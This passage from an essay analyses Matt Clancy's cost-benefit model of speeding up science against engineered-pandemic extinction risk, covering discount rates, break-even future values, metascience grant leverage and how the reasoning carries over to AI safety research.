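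Habryka was prepared to accept a discount rate that falls over time, perhaps 1% for the next few years, 0.1% for the next few centuries and 0.01% for the next few thousand years. There is a good argument for a falling rate even if the yearly risk of extinction is constant but unknown. The futures that last are mostly those in which the risk was low all along, so low-risk possibilities dominate the long-run average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, once the present regime ends, the yearly risk of extinction is one in a million. That possibility alone adds 100,000 years to the expected length of the future, five times the superforecasters' threshold.

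The objection fails as a criticism of the 0.47% rate because Clancy does not recommend that rate. It is the discount rate at which the two choices were equally good on the experts' forecasts in his first version, and he says that anyone who uses a lower rate should prefer the pause. The objection works better against his treatment of the superforecasters. He calls their threshold very high because 0.05% is far below the rates economists use, but economists chose those rates to weigh ordinary costs and benefits, and such rates may be a poor guide to the value of human survival.

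There is a case for Clancy's view, though, because the 0.05% figure depends on incomes growing by 1% a year for thousands of years. Without that growth, the discount rate would have to be about 0.005%, equivalent to a one in 19,000 chance of extinction each year. Clancy estimates the risk of extinction from causes other than AI at 0.08% a year, about fifteen times higher. If risks stay near that level, the future of a world like ours falls far short of the threshold. Reaching it would require humanity to become much safer, much richer or much more numerous.

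Habryka expects the last of these. If people settle space, the population could grow by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and a civilisation 100 times the size of today's would produce 19,000 years' worth of today's welfare in 190 years. Clancy similarly notes that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy could outweigh everything else in the calculation. But someone replied to Habryka that this only follows if a world with twice as many people is twice as good, and many philosophers reject that.

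A reader who is unsure which forecasters to believe does not need to decide whether humanity will settle space, because the break-even value of the future is then much lower than 19,000 years. Clancy's own odds imply an average extinction rate of about 0.006% a year, which puts the break-even value in the realistic model at about 480 years. By his method, that corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.4%. A pause would therefore be better at Davidson's rate of 0.2%, and science would be better at the American government's 1.1%. This comparison does not yet allow for the chance that science cannot hasten the danger or would help to end it.

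## What follows for choosing which research to speed up?

Even if the biosecurity experts are right about the danger, a pause in science helps only if it delays that danger without prolonging it. Clancy argues that it may not, because the knowledge behind the new weapons may already exist and faster science may bring defences sooner.

### If the dangerous knowledge already exists

The first argument rests on the assumption that biologists have already published what an attacker would need, and that only the skill to use it is scarce. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which Clancy cites, argues that the difficulty of the biology has held back weapons programmes more than a lack of materials has. AI could supply the missing skill, and AI companies would keep improving their models whatever happened to academic research. A pause would then sacrifice health and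 income without preventing any attacks.

In Clancy's simple model, science that cannot hasten the perils never does net harm, however deadly they are. Its social impact multiple is 305 at the experts' peril rate. The multiple is 227 if instead the danger is about to start and a pause in science could still delay it by a year.

Clancy puts the chance that we are already too late at 50%. He told 80,000 Hours that he is an economist, not a biologist, so the number mostly reflects ignorance. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 did not supply the skill, but the argument depends only on whether later models will. A bigger weakness is that Clancy treats the question as all or nothing. Published knowledge might be enough for one level of danger and new discoveries might raise it, in which case a pause would still delay the increase.

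### Racing to safety

The second argument is that science may end the time of perils as well as start it. In the podcast, Clancy imagines that the danger begins in 10 years and a cure for every infection arrives in 30. If science went twice as fast, the danger would begin in 5 years and the cure would arrive in 15, so people would face 10 dangerous years instead of 20. The same reasoning applies to the risk of extinction.

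This works only if the faster pace continues. A single year's gain before the danger starts makes both dates a year earlier, so they are still 20 years apart. The argument therefore supports a lasting reform of science better than it supports the one extra year that Clancy values in his model.

His evidence that science would respond comes from past epidemics. Budgets at the US National Institutes of Health usually change slowly, but the infectious disease institute's budget grew sharply in the 1980s, after AIDS appeared, and again in the 2000s, when officials feared bioterrorism. About 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 were about Covid, and researchers started more clinical trials than would be expected even from its potential death toll.

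These cases show that researchers change direction quickly, but finding a solution is harder. Clancy acknowledges that AIDS took a long time to bring under control, and that the mRNA vaccines against Covid drew on decades of earlier work. The tournament forecasts also give him some support, since the experts' figures imply that the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic, if the present regime lasts, falls from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% in the following half-century. But nobody asked the experts whether they expected better technology or better preparation to reduce the risk.

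Luisa Rodriguez objected that a society that meets the danger five years earlier will be less ready for it, because it will have had less time to prepare. Clancy agreed that delay is better if the answer is to stockpile protective equipment and build monitoring systems with existing technology. But he said that someone who thinks vaccines did more against Covid than lockdowns did might accept an earlier danger in exchange for an earlier technological solution. He thinks the argument for racing ahead is as likely to be right as wrong.

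In a 2016 model by the economist Chad Jones, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer, but staying alive matters as much as ever. A rich society therefore moves its inventors from ordinary products to safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner added in 2020 that a larger economy may be more dangerous in any given year. In that case, risk rises with growth until people are rich enough to spend heavily on safety, then falls. Faster growth raises the peak risk but shortens the dangerous period.

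Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up every sector together usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens. They make exceptions for extreme policy failures and for cases in which the acceleration itself adds to the risk. In a later version (2025), they stress that stagnation is unsafe once any risky technology exists, so the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

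The later version also separates the risk of living with a technology from the risk of the experiments that create new ones. According to a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), doing dangerous experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged. If risk rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, faster growth increases the total. Moving faster therefore helps against a danger that persists year after year, such as terrorists with access to a known method, but does not reduce the chance that an experiment goes wrong.

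The models also depend on someone choosing safety for everyone. Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a lack of coordination can keep risk from falling. This problem is serious for engineered pandemics, because one careless or hostile country can expose all the others, however much they spend on safety.

### A 6% chance, and what it is worth

Clancy treats the three questions as largely separate and multiplies his odds. For faster science not to be worth the extinction risk, the experts must be right (25%), new discoveries must still be needed to start the perils (50%), and science must be unable to speed the world to safety (50%). Together these have a 6.25% chance, so he puts the chance that faster science is good at more than 90%.

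Clancy says that a small chance of a very large loss can still decide the matter, but he declines to calculate an expected value because he distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience. The following calculation is not his. Multiplying the experts' extinction rate of 0.0229% by 6.25% gives about 0.0014% a year. In the realistic-health model, a year of science is worth about 0.028 years of present world welfare if the two groups' forecasts are weighted by Clancy's odds. Dividing 0.028 years by 0.0014% gives a break-even value for the future of roughly 2,000 years of present welfare.

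By Clancy's method, a future worth that much corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.19%, almost the same as the 0.2% that Davidson used. Someone who shares Clancy's odds and Davidson's discount rate should therefore think faster science is very probably good, yet be nearly indifferent to it.

The 6% leaves out the cases in which faster science lowers the risk of extinction. If the perils are coming anyway and science can end them, an extra year of science removes a year of danger. Suppose finding the defences takes 20 years of danger. The year removed at the end then counts for 0.98^20, or 0.67, of a year added at the start, because the regime may have ended by then. On Clancy's even odds, the expected extra exposure is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.17 of a year, compared with the 0.25 that his own multiplication implies. The break-even future rises to about 3,000 years. If finding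 the defences takes 50 years, the break-even future falls to about 1,500 years.

The odds are a larger source of error, since two of the three are guesses. They may also depend on each other, because AI strong enough to unlock published knowledge might also speed up the search for defences, or end the present regime before the defences matter.

### What a metascience grant buys

These odds matter more to a funder of metascience than to a funder of ordinary research, because metascience multiplies the effects of science, both good and bad. Clancy's best estimate is that the average dollar spent on science returns about 60 times its value, or about 70 times without the dangers. He told 80,000 Hours that even 70 is too low for Open Philanthropy to fund science in general.

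A grant that makes science work better can do far more. Clancy imagines spending $1 billion a year to make the world's $360 billion of science 10% more effective. The improvement would be worth an extra $36 billion of science, and at $70 of benefit per dollar that comes to about $2.5 trillion. He calls this a return of around 2,000 times the money spent. (The exact figure is 2,520, or 2,160 with the multiple of 60.)

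Clancy says the 10% is invented, so the 2,000 illustrates leverage and is not an estimate for any real grant. Still, a $1 billion programme would need to make science only 0.28% more effective to do as much good as spending the same sum directly on research.

A reform of peer review that speeds up research increases the benefits and harms of science in the same proportion, so a high multiple doesn't protect us if science turns out to be harmful on balance. Clancy estimates that science running 10% faster is about a year ahead after ten years, so the time of perils starts a year sooner.

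### Two goals, two instruments

Clancy recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk in parallel, with somewhat more effort going to speed. Funders could then mostly ignore the effect of one on the other. He relies on the economic principle that separate problems call for separate policies. For example, he would rather governments cut taxes to help growth and subsidise renewable energy to limit climate change than slow the whole economy to cut emissions. He makes an exception for research whose danger is unusually clear, such as gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens so that they spread more easily or do more harm.

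Clancy's report changed how Open Philanthropy's programme chose grants. While working on it, he assumed by default that a grant could do harm, and he favoured social science partly because few people worry about its misuse. Afterwards he treated faster science as probably good, asked the biosecurity team to look for dangers he might miss, and began to seek projects that reduce technological risk. Some colleagues still doubted that faster science is good by itself, but he said most accepted it when combined with these efforts to reduce risk. The fund he now leads has $120 million, according to Coefficient Giving.

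The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful research from harmful research. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". In his experience, secrecy about military science lasted perhaps five years. Clancy gives a modern example. Demand for video games paid for chips that do many calculations at once, and those chips, together with the text people put online, made large language models possible.

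Clancy replies that five years could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones (differential progress) would then need to work only for a short time. Von Neumann's objection also applies less to protection that does not depend on predicting discoveries. A stockpile of masks, or lamps that disinfect the air with ultraviolet light, would help against many pathogens, including unforeseen ones.

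A reader who replied to Clancy online liked the policy but pointed out that a side effect can sometimes outweigh the main goal. Someone who wants to travel and also to limit carbon emissions may do best to fly and donate to clean energy, but if the flight does more damage than the donation can undo, they should travel less. Whether two goals can be pursued separately therefore depends on how much harm pursuing one causes and how cheaply work on the other can repair it.

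### How much safety makes up for a year of speed?

Clancy's model can be used to calculate how much a programme that speeds up science must also cut the extinction rate to leave the total risk no higher. With a 2% yearly chance of a new regime, the time of perils lasts 50 years on average. Starting it a year early makes it one year, or 2%, longer, so a programme that brings science forward by a year must cut the extinction rate by about 2% for the whole of the perils. In general, the required cut equals the yearly chance of a new regime (1 − p), so if that chance were 5%, the cut would be 5%.

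Ordinary scientific progress falls well short of this. Clancy assumes that a year of better science would reduce the danger by 0.26%, as much as a year of science reduces ordinary mortality. That offsets only about an eighth of the added exposure. On the experts' forecasts, it raises the break-even value of the future from 95 years to 111 in the realistic model. Clancy had expected the effect to matter, and moved his long defence of it to an appendix when it turned out to be small.

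A programme aimed directly at the danger could plausibly do much better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought safeguards on AI models and DNA orders would cut the risk of a large epidemic by about two-thirds. That estimate is weak evidence about extinction risk, but if the same safeguards cut that risk by only about 2%, they would make up for about a year of faster science.

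This is the best argument for Clancy's policy, but it holds only if somebody funds the protective work at the necessary scale. A funder who pays only for speed is relying on others to do protective work that may never happen.

### AI research is a different case

Clancy leaves out AI catastrophe because companies drive progress in AI, and that is still a fair reason in a study of academic science. He also assumes that fundamental biology comes mainly from academic laboratories, but there is a prominent exception.

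AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. Its researchers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and the academic David Baker won the other half for designing new proteins. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that academic laboratories had worked out, so the company still depended on academic research.

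If AI companies do more of the world's biology, slowing university research will delay less of the danger, which strengthens the argument that it is too late. A metascience grant to universities would also bring less of the benefit. Companies would make the most important decisions about speed, and Clancy did not study their choices.

AlphaFold also bears on Clancy's doubts that AI will greatly speed up economic growth. In 2024 he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI able to do all human mental work would produce growth of around 20% a year. He thinks of an invention as a thousand tasks, from basic theory to manufacture, that can only partly substitute for one another. Computers became far more powerful at some of these tasks, but growth did not noticeably speed up because people still had to do the rest. He also notes that countries 50 years behind the United States could copy its technology,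 yet even the most successful grew at about 10% a year. AlphaFold is consistent with this view, since a predicted protein shape can speed up the search for a drug, but companies still have to test the drug on people. One case cannot show how long such delays will last. Clancy said rapid adoption of AI across many industries would change his mind.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) models risks from AI itself more closely than Clancy does. He asks how large a one-off chance of extinction people should accept for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, as in Clancy's model.

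| γ | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises growth | If AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, even infinite consumption adds only a limited amount to a person's welfare, so it justifies little risk. Longer lives do not lose value in this way, because years of life gained and years lost to extinction are measured in the same units. Jones counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, but he notes that many would set stricter limits.

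His result suggests that Clancy's choice of logarithmic utility, which gives income gains a lot of weight, matters less than it seems to. If the income gains from science counted for nothing, the health gains would remain, and the break-even level of danger in the parent's choice would fall from 0.193% a year to 0.13%, still more than three times the experts' peril rate.

Someone weighing an AI safety project that might also speed up dangerous capabilities can make a comparison like Clancy's. They can ask how much sooner the project would bring the capability, whether another laboratory would soon have found it anyway, and how much the project would lower the risk for as long as the danger lasts. If the project brings the capability forward by a month, and the dangerous period would otherwise last five years, it must cut the yearly risk by about 1.6% to keep the total risk the same.

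Clancy's numbers do not apply to AI research, because they rest on forecasts about pathogens and on the historical benefits of science as a whole. In his model, delay is valuable partly because advanced AI may arrive first and end the danger from pathogens. When AI is the danger, delay is valuable only if people use the time to make AI safer, or if something else would end the threat.

Clancy's advice to ignore most interactions between speed and safety doesn't carry over to AI safety research. Better peer review affects dangerous biology only indirectly, through thousands of other people's projects. But a safety researcher who finds a way to make a model follow instructions more reliably may, within months, make the model more useful for dangerous work. That is closer to gain-of-function research, which Clancy would examine project by project, than to the general reforms he is content to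 fund.
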